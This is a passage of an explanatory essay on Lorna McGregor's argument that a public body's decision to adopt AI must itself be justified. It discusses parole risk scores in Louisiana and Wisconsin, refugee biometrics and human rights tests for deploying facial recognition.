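# Lorna McGregor's "Accountability for Governance Choices in Artificial Intelligence": the argument and what followed

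## The debate before the afterword: global bodies, accountability and Benvenisti's 2018 Foreword

*Accountability for Governance Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) is a seven-page article by Lorna McGregor, professor of international human rights law at the University of Essex. McGregor argues that a public body that adopts artificial intelligence is making a choice about how it governs, and that it must justify this choice as well as control the technology. The article is an afterword replying to the Foreword, the long essay that opened the 2018 volume of the *European Journal of International Law*.

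Eyal Benvenisti, Whewell Professor of International Law at Cambridge, wrote the Foreword, *Upholding Democracy amid the Challenges of New Technology*, which covers much more than AI. Benvenisti (2018) traces how international lawyers came to demand that global institutions answer for what they do, and then asks whether the methods they developed can survive new information technology. Accountability has a fairly strict meaning in this debate. One party must account for its conduct to another that has the authority to demand this and some power to impose a sanction or obtain a remedy if the account is poor.

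### From trust to scrutiny

Benvenisti's history starts after the Second World War, when lawyers viewed international organisations with what he calls "irrefutable trust". They assumed that legal discipline and review by courts were unnecessary and would even hinder the organisations' success. The law that developed from this assumption shielded the organisations from scrutiny by their own organs or outsiders, and placed no inherent legal obligations on them. Benvenisti adds that, to a degree, it still does both.

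This trust outlasted the Cold War, and mistrust of global governance began to enter legal debate only well after 1989. Lawyers gradually accepted that the law ought to discipline these organisations too. From the mid-1990s, scholars looked for the conditions under which people could trust global bodies again. They borrowed mostly from domestic public law, which governs how a state's own agencies must treat people. The ideas they borrowed centred on communication: a body should hear the people its decisions affect and explain itself to them. Benvenisti calls this growing expectation a "culture of accountability". He thinks it may have taken root by 2018, though its legal tools were still taking shape and lawyers often contested them.

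As Klabbers, Lustig and colleagues (2021) point out in *International Law and Democracy Revisited*, democracy presupposes a people and a bounded political community, and both are missing above the level of the state. This is one reason to borrow from administrative law rather than simply ask for democracy. Administrative law requires less, because unelected officials can still publish their plans, listen to objections, give reasons and submit to review.

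### Global administrative law and the World Bank's Inspection Panel

Global administrative law applies principles of this kind (transparency, participation, reason-giving, review) to bodies that regulate across borders. In the early 2000s, a research project at New York University School of Law set out to bring together the scattered practice. Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart (2004), in *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law*, included treaty-based organisations such as the World Trade Organization, the UN Security Council and the World Bank, as well as informal networks of national officials such as the Basel Committee of bank regulators. The 2005 journal version described a growing body of law that few people had noticed and that was not yet an organised field. The field also includes private bodies. Kingsbury (2005), in *Global Governance as Administration*, gives the example of the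 Forest Stewardship Council, which writes criteria for sustainable forestry, certifies products against them, and faces the same demands for consultation and reasoned decisions as a public regulator.

The World Bank's Inspection Panel is an example of these tools in use. In the early 1990s the Bank drew heavy criticism over dam projects in India's Narmada Valley that would displace more than 100,000 people. In 1993 it set up the Panel, which independently investigates complaints from communities that say a Bank project has harmed them. According to Devex's *Inspection Panel marks 25 years of accountability at the World Bank*, the Bank was the first international financial institution to create such a body, and nearly 20 others had followed the model by 2018. *Accountability Mechanisms of Multilateral Development Banks and the Law of International Responsibility*, paraphrasing the lawyer David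 Hunter, dates the birth of accountability as a concept in international law to 1993. If so, the practice began slightly before the scholarship that Benvenisti describes.

The Panel and a sister body at the World Bank Group had handled nearly 250 complaints when Ta and Graham (2018) observed, in *Can Quasi-Judicial Bodies at the World Bank Provide Justice*, that nobody yet systematically understood how effective they were. *The Perspectives Project*, a collection of essays for the Panel's thirtieth anniversary, is more critical. It says that such mechanisms have often disappointed the communities that sought a remedy from them and have often failed to change the institutions themselves. So the tools Benvenisti feared for were already fairly weak.

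The field was also criticised for leaving out democracy. Its early framing deliberately "bracketed" the question as too ambitious for global administration, and Kingsbury, Donaldson and Vallejo (2016) concede in *Global Administrative Law and Deliberative Democracy* that many readers found this unpersuasive. Klabbers and colleagues divide the scholarship into optimists, who point to real gains in transparency and accountability, and pessimists, who find that money and power dominate more than ever. They also report Jochen von Bernstorff's finding that the case for letting outsiders take part has changed. International institutions once admitted selected private groups because they were useful for advancing common goals. The more recent argument is that broad participation makes the institutions more legitimate, and its newest form favours organisations of those "most affected".

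Global bodies therefore depend heavily on communication with the people they affect. A national agency that stops listening still answers to a minister, who answers to voters. A global body has at most a long, weak chain of accountability through its member states, so if communication with affected people fails, little accountability remains.

### Why Benvenisti thinks the tools may fail

Benvenisti calls this exchange bidirectional communication. The body tells people what it is doing and why, people answer, and their answer can change the decision. In McGregor's reading, he treats it as a central tool of accountability. He worries that new forms of governance work without it, because machines make decisions from raw data and nobody has to talk to the people affected.

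A hypothetical aid agency used to choose which villages to support by sending staff to hold meetings there. It now uses a computer model to rank the villages by need from satellite images and phone records. The villagers supply this data without speaking to anyone, and they do not know which data affected the ranking. If the agency tells them that their village came 212th, they learn the result but get no reasons they could dispute. A complaints panel would help less here than it does with a dam, which people can see. Kikarea and Menashe (2019), in *The global governance of cyberspace*, list the "invisibility" of algorithmic decisions among their dangers, along with their spread into nearly every area of life.

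Raw data replaces the villagers' own account when the model ranks their village. But the agency could still hold a meeting about whether to use the model and what should go into it, so it decides whether the villagers also lose their say over the decision to automate. McGregor's argument concerns this choice.

The second half of Benvenisti's worry is about the public at large. The accountability school took for granted that, in his words, "the more communication, the better". That was reasonable when information was scarce and institutions were secretive. But Benvenisti argues that voters have become users, who get their information from fragmented and privately owned marketplaces of ideas that others manipulate for economic and political gain. Kikarea and Menashe explain that people have limited attention and face far more news than they can take in, much of it contradictory and some of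 it fake. Social media companies respond by filtering each user's feed to match their preferences. Users then see fewer views unlike their own, which arguably deepens polarisation. Because hardly anyone can see how the filter works, companies and governments can use it to steer opinion. In this environment, an institution may publish every document it has without making the public any better able to judge it.

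It is not obvious who could fix this. Drawing on the Foreword, Kikarea and Menashe note that domestic law differs too much between countries to deal with a global problem alone, and that it may restrict freedoms too far. Self-regulation by the platforms has fallen short, mostly because profit-seeking companies have been slow to adopt proper procedures. Benvenisti (2018) still treats the internet as within the reach of government. In a passage of *Upholding Democracy Amid the Challenges of New Technology* that the journal later corrected, he insists that cyberspace consists of infrastructure on states' territory, run by people under state authority, and he quotes two other scholars who say that states control it when it suits them. He concludes that the law of global governance must now protect human dignity and the survival of the democratic state, as well as keep global bodies accountable.

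Fragmented media weaken the public that is supposed to scrutinise the institution, while automated decisions change what there is to scrutinise inside it. McGregor's afterword deals mainly with the first concern.

### Dignity and discretion

McGregor picks two arguments from the Foreword's long discussion, both about decisions that algorithms make or support. An algorithm here is a series of coded instructions that takes a computer to a specified endpoint, a definition that Aust (2018), in *Undermining Human Agency and Democratic Infrastructures*, takes from the sociologist Deborah Lupton. Benvenisti is troubled by algorithms that look for patterns in large sets of data about people.

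Benvenisti's first argument is about dignity. As McGregor explains, such algorithms work by correlation, not causation, and their results hold for a group or a population without determining anything about a particular member. Benvenisti argues that sorting people into groups by factors fixed in advance amounts to "stereotyped objectifying" and directly conflicts with the idea that the law must treat each individual as unique.

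In a made-up example, a benefits office has records on 10,000 past claimants, 750 of whom it overpaid. A statistical model picks out 1,000 people who had changed both job and address within a year. The office had overpaid 300 of them, or 30%, compared with 450 of the remaining 9,000, or 5%. It therefore gives each new claimant who has recently changed job and address a risk score of 30%, six times the score of everyone else. These scores are correct as statements about the two groups.

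Now an official reviews one of the high-scoring claimants. Of every ten past claimants with the same profile, the office overpaid three and paid seven the right amount. The official cannot tell from the score whether this claimant was overpaid, but can tell from payslips. If the office skips the payslips and stops paying everyone with the profile, then in a group of 1,000 like the one in its records, it wrongs 700 people. It also misses 450 of the 750 overpayments, because those are in the low-risk group.

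More data helps, but perhaps less than one would hope. Suppose the office adds a third trait, having two employers at once, and the 1,000 split into 200 people with an overpayment rate of 60% and 800 with a rate of 22.5%. Our claimant's score changes to 60% or 22.5% depending on that one trait, though the amount the office actually paid has not changed. Even in the 60% group, the office would be wrong about 80 of the 200 people if it treated them all as overpaid. Better traits could in principle push the rates close to 0 or 100%. Until they do, the score is a reason to look at a case but cannot settle it.

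Benvenisti's second argument concerns discretion, the power and duty of a decision-maker to weigh the circumstances of each case with an open mind. He regards discretion as a central feature of global administrative law and argues that algorithms distort the duty to exercise it openly. Part of the difficulty is that an algorithm's designers, or the data it learned from, determine which facts count and how much before a claimant is heard, whereas an official with discretion can decide after hearing the claimant that some unusual fact matters a great deal. Kikarea and Menashe object similarly that an algorithm weighs its factors rigidly and that no set of weights suits every scenario.

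An obvious reply to the dignity argument is that human officials also judge people by category. A caseworker who has learned to distrust claimants who move house often is applying a group rule too, less accurately and with no written record. Cass Sunstein, whom Kikarea and Menashe cite on this point, has claimed that algorithms could correct human biases. The law also classifies people all the time. A pension age treats everyone aged 64 alike, whatever their health, and few people call that an insult to human dignity. Benvenisti states the argument so broadly that it seems to count against these ordinary classifications as well. The argument is stronger where an office treats the score as the answer and gives the person no real chance to show that their case is different, though it is then nearly the same as the argument about discretion.

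The discretion argument is narrower and therefore harder to rebut. It applies only where the law requires individual judgement. Checking whether an applicant has turned 65, for example, involves no discretion. Where the law does require such judgement, greater accuracy on average does not fully answer the argument, because the official owes the duty to each person whose case they decide.

Both arguments already had real examples in 2018. Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts by spreading a person's yearly income evenly over the fortnights, which produced serious errors for anyone with irregular work. Although the scheme made no prediction about a group, it made a similar kind of error by using a computed average in place of the facts of a case. Ng (2025), in *Combatting the Code book forum*, names Robodebt, Michigan's MiDAS system and the British Post Office scandal among the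 failures of automation that have harmed hundreds of thousands of people. Langford (2020), in *Taming the Digital Leviathan*, brought errors in the Australian and Ontario welfare systems into the human rights debate.

### Algorithmic accountability in the 2010s

By the time Benvenisti wrote, a research literature on such problems had been growing for about a decade, mostly outside international law. Danielle Citron's "Technological Due Process" (2008) examined what happens to fair hearings when agencies automate, and warned that officials may defer to the computer. In 2014 Citron and Frank Pasquale extended the concern to the scores that firms assign to people, and the title of Pasquale's *The Black Box Society* (2015) gave the secrecy of such systems a lasting name. Nicholas Diakopoulos proposed in 2015 that journalists investigate algorithms as they would any other holder of power. Much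 of the early work called for transparency, but Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued in 2016 that seeing inside a system does not necessarily enable people to understand it or hold anyone responsible. A year later Joshua Kroll and colleagues, in "Accountable Algorithms", proposed technical methods by which an agency could prove that it had applied the same rule to everybody without publishing its code. Others worked on bias, on risk scores in criminal sentencing, and on the idea of a licensing agency modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration. Later writers brought this literature closer to the law of public bodies. Gottardo (2021), for example, in *Building Global Algorithmic Accountability Regimes*, wanted to combine human rights law with administrative, data protection and anti-discrimination law. However, most of the literature that McGregor surveyed in the afterword dealt with how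 to make an organisation's use of an algorithm transparent, explainable and fair once the algorithm was already in use.

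## McGregor's argument: the decision to use AI must itself be justified

McGregor does not dispute most of this literature and regards it as a critical part of accountability, but considers it incomplete because it starts after a public body has decided to use AI. Nobody therefore has to ask why the body changed the way it works.

McGregor calls this approach technology-led. The afterword proposes to add an actor-focused layer, which starts from the organisation, its mandate (the task and powers that the law gives it) and its reasons for wanting the technology. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

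1. A public body that departs from an established way of working must normally justify this in public, because established methods embody standards of fairness.
2. Adopting AI can be such a departure. It can remove, reduce or rearrange officials' discretion even where a human stays involved.
3. The departure tends to escape scrutiny, because people treat technology as a mere instrument and see only an upgrade.
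4. Technology-led accountability does not correct this, since it accepts the technology and adapts the principles of accountability to fit.
5. Therefore scrutiny must begin with the body's choice to adopt the technology, and then go on to the technology itself.

McGregor states the first premise as true "in any other context" and cites nothing for it. It is too strong as a description, because a benefits office can often redesign its forms or halve the length of its interviews without consulting anyone, and international organisations, by Benvenisti's own account, had almost no duty to explain themselves for decades. The premise works better as a principle about methods that protect people, such as a hearing before an official with an open mind. The argument could also rest on a weaker premise, that a body must give the same justification for a change it makes with a computer as for the same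 change made without one. If a parole board would have to explain why it had stopped interviewing prisoners, it should also have to explain this when software is the reason.

### A parole board with a risk score

The second premise needs further argument, because defenders of automation can reply that discretion survives as long as a human remains "in" or "on" the loop. In McGregor's usage, a human in the loop makes the decision and the algorithm only informs it, while a human on the loop reviews decisions the algorithm has made.

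McGregor tests the first arrangement on a parole hearing for someone convicted of a serious crime. The board members read a risk score along with the rest of the file and are formally free to ignore it. McGregor gives two reasons why they might not. The score looks scientific, so they may give it more weight than it deserves. They also know that if they release a prisoner with a high score who then reoffends, they will have to explain why they "went against" the algorithm. Keeping someone in prison who would not have reoffended is a mistake too, but it is almost impossible to detect. Even a board member who is quite sceptical of the score may therefore follow it.

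McGregor bases the first reason on Citron's 2008 article, which describes benefits systems in Colorado, California and Texas that made vast numbers of wrong decisions even though eligibility workers reviewed and finalised the results. Citron blames automation bias, the habit of accepting a computer's answer instead of looking for information oneself. But Colorado's workers also entered fictitious data to get around the system's errors, so at least some of them had noticed the errors. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff who screened calls to a child maltreatment hotline were less likely to follow an algorithm's score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Deference seems to vary considerably between workplaces. McGregor says only that officials "may" defer, which is about as much as this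 evidence supports.

The afterword gives no evidence for the second reason, fear of blame, but it is plausible. ProPublica cites a researcher at the Prison Policy Initiative who attributes falling parole numbers in more than two dozen US states partly to boards' fear of a public backlash. Boards evidently have this fear even without an algorithm, and a high score on file would give their critics more to quote.

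With a human on the loop, the scope for discretion depends on the terms of the review. If the reviewer may look only for clear unfairness or discrimination, and cannot consider the facts and evidence afresh, McGregor thinks discretion will rarely play any part. Such a reviewer could check that the software had used the right prisoner's record, but could do nothing if it took no account of the prisoner's two years in drug treatment.

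Livermore (2025), in *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance*, reaches a similar conclusion from a different worry. Officials who argue with their superiors or delay orders they dislike make it harder for a government to abuse its power. Livermore fears that automation will remove this capacity for resistance, and that isolated workers clicking "approve" would preserve human control only in form. McGregor is more concerned with the prisoner's hearing than with the state's power over its own staff, but both deny that having a human involved is enough. Resistance can also do harm, since the same freedom allows an official to steer a contract to a relative. Livermore accepts that Albania, which has announced that an AI system will choose its government suppliers, may have a defensible reason to give up some of this resistance.

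### One score, three uses

Louisiana has since provided a real parole case that is more extreme than McGregor's. About a decade ago, the state's corrections department and Louisiana State University researchers built a risk tool called TIGER to identify which classes or counselling a prisoner needed. In 2018, officials began using its scores in parole decisions as well. A 2024 law then limited parole hearings to prisoners whom TIGER rates as low risk. According to a 2025 investigation by ProPublica and Verite News, no other state uses risk scores to exclude prisoners automatically in this way.

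Between 2018 and 2024, board members made the parole decisions themselves, with mixed results. Some refused parole to anyone with a moderate or high score, while others cared more about what the prisoner had done since the conviction. At a 2021 hearing for Alonzo Allen, whom TIGER rated a moderate risk, one member asked whether the instrument might be wrong, and the board voted unanimously to release him. Calvin Alexander had the same rating and a similar criminal history. He was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair when the state cancelled his 2024 hearing two months before it was due, without anyone on the board having considered his case.

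The board still reviews some of the prisoners whom the score excludes. According to the Louisiana Board of Pardons and Committee on Parole's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), it reviews those due for mandatory release on good-time credits and considers what supervision they should have afterwards. It cannot make them eligible for parole. This is close to the limited review that McGregor warned about, in which a human looks at the file but cannot change the main decision.

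An audit of TIGER's accuracy or racial bias could have given similar results in all three periods, because the main change was in how the state used the score. This is good evidence for the second and fourth premises, and better than any in the afterword.

The Louisiana case fits the third premise less well, however. The governor campaigned for a crackdown on parole, and the legislature passed the law in a special session on crime, so the change did not go unnoticed. The bill's author did describe it as a kind of upgrade, telling a Senate committee that he wanted to make the system "run more efficiently and effectively" because too many unrealistic petitions were reaching the board. But ProPublica found that the number of cases the board heard had already fallen by 40% between 2016 and 2023. The board's executive director later defended the reforms to ProPublica as "the will of the citizens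 of Louisiana". The third premise probably fits an agency that quietly buys software better than it fits a contested law, although open debate did not produce a well-supported reason here either.

Parole releases fell by 78%, from 858 in the two years before the governor took office to 185 in the two years after. The score cannot explain the whole drop, because the 2024 law also required unanimous votes and longer clean disciplinary records, the governor appointed most of the board, and an earlier reform had already greatly reduced the number of eligible prisoners.

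### What each approach would ask

The table gives examples of questions that someone taking each approach might ask about a parole system that uses a risk score. The questions do not come from the afterword.

| Technology-led questions | Actor-focused questions |
|---|---|
| How often does the score wrongly mark people as high risk? | What problem does the board want to solve, and does the problem exist? |
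| Do the errors fall more heavily on one group? | How much discretion will board members lose, and is that acceptable? |
| Can prisoners see and correct the data behind their scores? | Did prisoners, victims and board members have a say before adoption? |
| Do board members understand what the score means? | Could the board get the same benefit with more staff or better files? |
| Does the score fall when a prisoner completes treatment? | Is parole meant to reward rehabilitation, and will it still do so? |

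Good technology-led work can answer the questions in the left-hand column in detail. Prisons in Catalonia have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to support staff evaluations, which judges consider when deciding parole requests. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) assembled data on about 17,500 releases and built models that were more accurate than the existing tool and had smaller gaps in error rates between groups. They also made sure that progress in rehabilitation lowers a prisoner's score. Because models that are about equally accurate can still disagree about the same person, Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk level that any of these models produces.

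This proposal is technical, but it also rests on a judgment that the prisoner should get the benefit of the doubt. The choice to count rehabilitation, which TIGER leaves out, likewise reflects a view of what parole is for. The columns are therefore less separate than McGregor's labels suggest, and an engineer working through the left one will keep encountering questions from the right. Under the actor-focused approach, somebody with authority over the parole system must answer those questions openly, before an engineer has to settle them by default.

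### Refugees, police and hospitals

McGregor uses three more cases to show that the problem is wider than discretion in a hearing. The case of the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, comes from *Data, Detection, and the Redistribution of the Sensible in International Law* (Johns, 2017), which opens with an Afghan woman at a repatriation centre near Peshawar in 2002. A camera photographed one of her eyes, an alarm sounded, and UNHCR refused her a modest cash grant because its iris records showed that she had already received help that year, which she admitted when officials asked. Johns contrasts this kind of registration with two UNHCR field guides from the 1990s, in which computers had only a small supporting role in an "intensely human" process. For McGregor, the contrast shows that a global body can radically change how it makes decisions by changing its equipment. McGregor also takes from Johns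 the warning that people may reject authority if they cannot understand how it works.

One of the guides covers registration and the other the distribution of supplies, although McGregor describes them as being about "refugee determinations", which suggests decisions on who legally counts as a refugee. The difference matters for the argument because whether someone has already collected a grant is a question of fact, and a scanner that answers it takes away little discretion. The case is better evidence that an organization's reasons for adopting a technology need examining. Sullivan (2017), in *"Taking on the Technicalities" of International Law*, notes that UNHCR moved to biometrics partly to avoid indirectly financing terrorism, and that donors valued the more accurate population data. Measuring the scanner's error rate would not reveal this. Sullivan also thinks that Johns's brief and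 openly speculative case studies cannot easily support broad claims about global inequality, so McGregor is relying on fairly limited evidence here.

Predictive policing software forecasts where crime is likely or who may be involved in it. Critics usually object that it invades privacy and leads to profiling. McGregor adds that officers may come to depend on instructions from their tablets, and so spend less time talking to residents and using their own experience. The afterword calls this "tablet policing". Even a perfectly accurate and unbiased forecast could have this effect, because the harm would come from a decision to prioritise that way of working. In principle, this is the clearest of the three cases, but it is hypothetical. McGregor reports a concern and gives no example of a police force where community policing declined for this reason.

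The health case shows that a change can serve a mandate. McGregor cites a 2018 report by Future Advocacy, a think tank, and the Wellcome Trust, a health research foundation, which suggested that automating routine paperwork could give doctors and nurses more time with patients. The same report warned that health systems may need fewer staff as more tasks become automatable, which would leave fewer nurses to spend that time with patients. Two members of Future Advocacy, Fenech and Buston (2020), later cast some doubt on whether AI would save time. They observed in *AI in Cardiac Imaging* that earlier technologies in clinics may well have increased workloads, and they considered it unknown whether AI would be different. A hospital that justifies a purchase by predicting that it will save time ought therefore to check later whether it did.

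### Trade-offs when money is short

The police and health cases both involve what McGregor calls mandate trade-offs, where a body gains technical capacity but loses some other part of its work. The risk grows when budgets shrink. Suppose a police force's budget falls from £10 million to £9 million in the same year that it spends £500,000 on forecasting software. That leaves £8.5 million for everything else, so the rest of the force takes a 15% cut instead of a 10% cut. If the force closes two neighbourhood stations as a result, an audit of the software will not cover the closures.

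Tight budgets are also one reason organisations turn to technology. Jacobsen, Sandvik and McDonald (2018), in *Humanitarian Experimentation*, describe aid organisations that adopt new technologies because they must do "more with less". They argue that this often amounts to experimenting on people without accountability. McGregor takes the idea of organisational trade-offs from an earlier article by the same three scholars. None of this shows how often technology displaces other work, and in the made-up police force the software might save more than it costs. But an organisation can hardly claim that a system serves its mandate if it has considered only the part of the mandate that the system carries out.

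### Friction before adoption

McGregor wants a decision to adopt technology to be transparent, subject to review and open to participation, consultation and feedback. The body making it should explain why it needs to change, how the change advances the principles behind its mandate and, if the change damages those principles, whether it can repair the damage. *The Automated Administrative State* proposes a similar test for US agencies, which should adopt a tool only if it strengthens the basis of their legitimacy. That basis includes expertise and the ability to adapt, which careless automation can weaken.

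McGregor uses the term "points of friction" for stages at which others can test a body's assumptions by raising different views that the body has to address. McGregor observes that these points often come only after the body has decided to use the technology, when the remaining questions are how it should operate and how to limit the harm. Moving them earlier would also restore the bidirectional communication that Benvenisti feared losing, because the people affected could comment on whether to use the technology at all. They may well draw distinctions that a technical team would miss. In a UK survey that Fenech and Buston report, 45% of respondents wanted AI to help diagnose disease, but only 17% wanted it to take on other tasks of doctors and nurses, such as breaking bad news.

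Pennsylvania shows how much the timing matters. In 2010 its legislature ordered the state's sentencing commission to develop a risk tool for judges. Pruss (2023) recounts in *Ghosting the Machine* that the commission received more than 100 public testimonies between 2017 and 2019, overwhelmingly negative. It took many of them seriously, changing the tool to predict reconviction instead of rearrest, because arrests partly reflect racial profiling, and no longer showing judges the detailed scores. But its staff said the law obliged them to produce a tool, and courts began using it in July 2020. By then it did little more than prompt judges to seek additional information about some defendants. Most of the judges Pruss interviewed ignored it, and the commission's analysis found no effect on sentencing.

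The public was consulted before deployment but years after the decision, so it could change the tool but not stop it. This supports McGregor's point about the stage at which friction belongs, which here would have meant legislative hearings in 2010, with the option of having no tool at all. It also shows that the body running the consultation may not be the one that made the decision.

The afterword does not deal with this difficulty, because it does not say who should review the decision. A court, an ombudsman, a parliament or an organisation's own governing board could do so, with very different powers. McGregor sets no standard of review either. A reviewer might ask only whether the decision-maker considered the alternatives and gave a reason, a test Louisiana's legislature could probably meet. A stricter reviewer might require evidence that the new method serves the mandate better than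 the old one, and the claim about the backlog of parole petitions would then be hard to defend.

There is also no threshold for when a change is large enough to need scrutiny. McGregor accepts that some uses of technology carry little risk and leave the body's methods unchanged. A hospital, for example, should not have to hold a public consultation over appointment reminders. But someone has to examine a system to tell whether it is one of these uses, and the answer can change over time. McGregor's answer is a model of accountability that can predict how technology will distort governance choices, which is very difficult. A review in 2018, when TIGER was one factor among many, might reasonably have approved it, but the state would still have needed a second review in 2024.

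## Replies, objections and proposed legal tests since 2019

The journal printed two afterwords to Benvenisti's Foreword, one by McGregor and one by Casini (2018). Casini's *Googling Democracy?* covers global administrative law as well as fake news and disinformation, which Casini considers probably among the most harmful threats to democracy today. Benvenisti's rejoinder, *Toward Algorithmic Checks and Balances*, appeared in the same issue.

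The afterword leaves open what would count as a good enough reason for adopting AI. McGregor gave a fuller answer later in 2019 in *International human rights law as a framework for algorithmic accountability*, a longer article written with Murray and Ng, who had both commented on the afterword. The article proposes using human rights law to judge decisions to adopt AI.

### What human rights law adds

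Human rights law already lists things that states must not do to people, so a reviewer can say what counts as harm without inventing a new standard. It also requires states to prevent violations, monitor what happens, hold those responsible to account and provide a remedy. McGregor and colleagues apply these duties to the whole life of an algorithm, from the first idea through design to daily use, so the duties begin before anyone has bought or built anything.

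One of their examples, the Wisconsin case of Eric Loomis, shows why the timing matters. Loomis objected that he could not challenge the risk score used in his sentencing because he could not find out how the software, COMPAS, weighed its factors. The court acknowledged the difficulty and noted that the weights were a trade secret. It also noted that COMPAS compared defendants with a national sample, although nobody had yet completed a study to check it against Wisconsin's population. The state could have raised both points before any judge saw a score.

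McGregor and colleagues find that human rights law may rule out algorithms altogether for some decisions. This is most likely for decisions about a person's liberty that an algorithm would make alone, because its results describe only groups. In other cases, the law may require changes or extra safeguards, and the organisation may have to delay the launch until these are ready.

The third finding concerns unpredictable systems, such as models that go on learning while in use and so can produce different results from similar inputs a few months apart. When such a system goes wrong, the organisation using it may plead that nobody could have foreseen the error. McGregor and colleagues think the organisation bears more responsibility for the harm if it knew that it could not predict the system's effects on people's rights and used it anyway.

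This finding is closest to the afterword, since it places the fault in the decision to deploy. But it needs some limit, because a hospital cannot fully predict what a new surgeon will do either, and few people would call the hiring reckless for that reason. Presumably the extra responsibility should depend on how serious the possible harm is and how much of the uncertainty the organisation could have removed by testing.

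McGregor and colleagues answer the charge that their framework is hostile to innovation by saying that they are asking for ordinary checks and balances, and that they treat decisions by algorithms the same way as decisions by people. They also acknowledge the framework's limits. Human rights law binds states directly and requires them to protect people from harm by companies, but so far it creates only "expectations" for the companies. Large technology companies work across many jurisdictions, which leaves gaps in enforcement, and victims still struggle to obtain a remedy from them. Some problems belong to other fields, such as data protection law.

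Human rights law is also limited as a response to the afterword in particular. It supplies a standard for the most serious part of the afterword's concern, but much less guidance on the rest. For example, a police force that closes two neighbourhood stations to pay for forecasting software may not have violated anyone's rights, yet McGregor wanted somebody to examine this kind of trade-off.

### Murray's test for deployment

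*Using Human Rights Law to Inform States' Decisions to Deploy AI* (Murray, 2020) sets out the questions a state official should ask when deciding whether to deploy AI. Its example is live facial recognition, in which software compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist. Murray had co-written an independent report on the London police's trial of the technology, and cites that report as evidence that states often deploy AI without detailed planning.

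Under the established test, a measure that interferes with rights should be in accordance with the law, pursue a legitimate aim and be "necessary in a democratic society". Most of the case law comes from the European Court of Human Rights, which reviews a measure after the state has adopted it. Murray wants officials to apply the test before deployment, which requires an impact assessment. Human rights law does not expressly require one, but Murray considers the duty implicit because a state cannot ensure it avoids violations without first finding out how its plans would affect people.

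Murray concentrates on necessity, arguing that the state should first name a specific objective. "Preventing crime" is a legitimate aim, but it describes nearly everything the police do, so it is too broad to establish how they will use the cameras. The state should then show why it needs to achieve the objective, say in what circumstances it will use the system, and compare the system with the alternatives. It should do all this before deployment and keep a record.

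At a border post, the objective might be to identify people suspected of belonging to banned terrorist organisations, so that officers can stop or question them. The need is easy to explain, since preventing murder is much more pressing than preventing petty theft. The law probably defines which organisations are banned, but when the police set out the circumstances, they should still say how a name gets onto the watchlist and how much evidence this takes. They should also say how long the cameras will run and who can see the data.

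Comparing facial recognition with the alternatives is harder. Border officers already check everyone's identity, can search a database and can look out for suspicious travel patterns. Facial recognition might still catch someone who carries false papers and has trained for officers' questions, but only if the authorities have a good photograph of that person. If they know a suspect mainly by aliases or movements, the cameras add little.

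The second example concerns people with outstanding arrest warrants who pass through one part of a city. The police should explain whether these people are hard to find, and whether that is true for all warrants or only those for certain offences. Officers can already visit the places a person usually goes, talk to relatives and associates, or wait for the next routine identity check. Murray would want to know how often these methods succeed, how long they take and how many serious offences the wanted people commit in the meantime. The state must also consider how likely a wanted person is to walk past the camera.

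Suppose a police force has 400 outstanding warrants and normally finds 360 of the people within six months. The case for facial recognition cameras then depends mostly on the other 40. If the force films outside a railway station for a month, scans 100,000 faces and finds four of the 40, it has scanned 25,000 people for each arrest. This might be defensible if the four are wanted for stabbings, but would be hard to defend if they had missed court dates for shoplifting.

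These questions deal only with how useful the system would be. Murray treats the assessment of harm as equally important but leaves it for the next stage, when the state knows what it is proposing and can weigh harm against usefulness. In the railway station example, the assessment would cover the people whom the software wrongly matched with the watchlist.

### Old capabilities and new ones

Comparing the technology with its alternatives also shows what kind of change it brings. A camera that confirms a traveller matches her passport does what a border officer already did, which Murray calls a continuation of an existing capability. A city that connects facial recognition to all its cameras and adds data analysis tools may be able to follow people's movements, map their personal networks and flag unusual behaviour. The police could not have done this without the technology, even with far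 more staff, so it is a step-change and calls for a more thorough assessment.

The distinction also determines whether the state may cite savings. When five officers with cameras can do work that once took twenty, the state can compare the wages saved with the price of the equipment and spend the difference on protecting rights elsewhere. Murray thinks such savings should count. The city-wide network has no earlier cost to compare, because officers never did the same job, so savings should arguably play no part in justifying it.

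This gives the actor-focused approach a rough threshold, which it had lacked, for when a change needs close scrutiny. The threshold can be hard to apply. Confirming that a traveller matches her passport takes one comparison, but searching for suspects with false papers means comparing every traveller with a whole watchlist, which no officer could do from memory. The terrorism example might therefore be a step-change even though it happens at the same desk as the passport check.

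A more serious difficulty is that the threshold measures only the state's gains, though McGregor worries at least as much about what officials lose. Louisiana's 2024 law took hearings away from many prisoners but gave the state no new power to predict reoffending. Read literally, the threshold would treat the law as a continuation, so the state could even cite the savings from holding fewer hearings. A better threshold would also cover changes that take away a person's chance to have a human consider their case.

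Murray's test works better for the earlier change in how Louisiana used its risk tool, from choosing classes to informing parole decisions. Murray calls this "mission creep" and requires a new analysis whenever the objective changes, so the state would have had to justify the tool again in 2018.

### Who took up the question

Murray cites the joint article for the idea that human rights law should guide decisions to deploy AI, and does not cite the afterword. Murray had co-written the article and commented on the afterword, and the same research grant supported the afterword and the 2020 essay, so this is more a case of colleagues developing their own idea than evidence that others adopted it.

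Others were raising similar questions at the time. Boing Boing's *Second wave Algorithmic Accountability* (2019) reported that critics had begun to ask whether an algorithm should do a job at all, after a decade of asking mostly about flaws in how it did the job. An outright ban could answer the new question. McGregor would also require an organisation that is allowed to use the technology to explain why it wants to.

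Haim (2024), in *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence*, comes close to the afterword's point that people wrongly treat technology as a mere instrument. Haim describes algorithms as parts of an organisation that can serve as instruments of bureaucratic governance, and finds this idea largely missing from the debate. But Haim doubts that legislatures and courts have the capacity or insight to control algorithms from outside, and proposes an "internal law" for agencies instead. This is one possible answer to the question of who should review the decision, but it has a weakness if McGregor is right about how organisations see technology, because the internal reviewers may work for the same managers who saw the technology as just an upgrade.

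### Langford: officials make mistakes too

Malcolm Langford, a law professor in Oslo, published *Taming the Digital Leviathan* in the same symposium as Murray's essay. It responds mainly to Philip Alston, the UN's expert on extreme poverty, who had warned in 2019 of a "digital welfare dystopia". Although Langford does not discuss McGregor, his essay challenges her afterword's premise that established ways of working embody standards of fairness.

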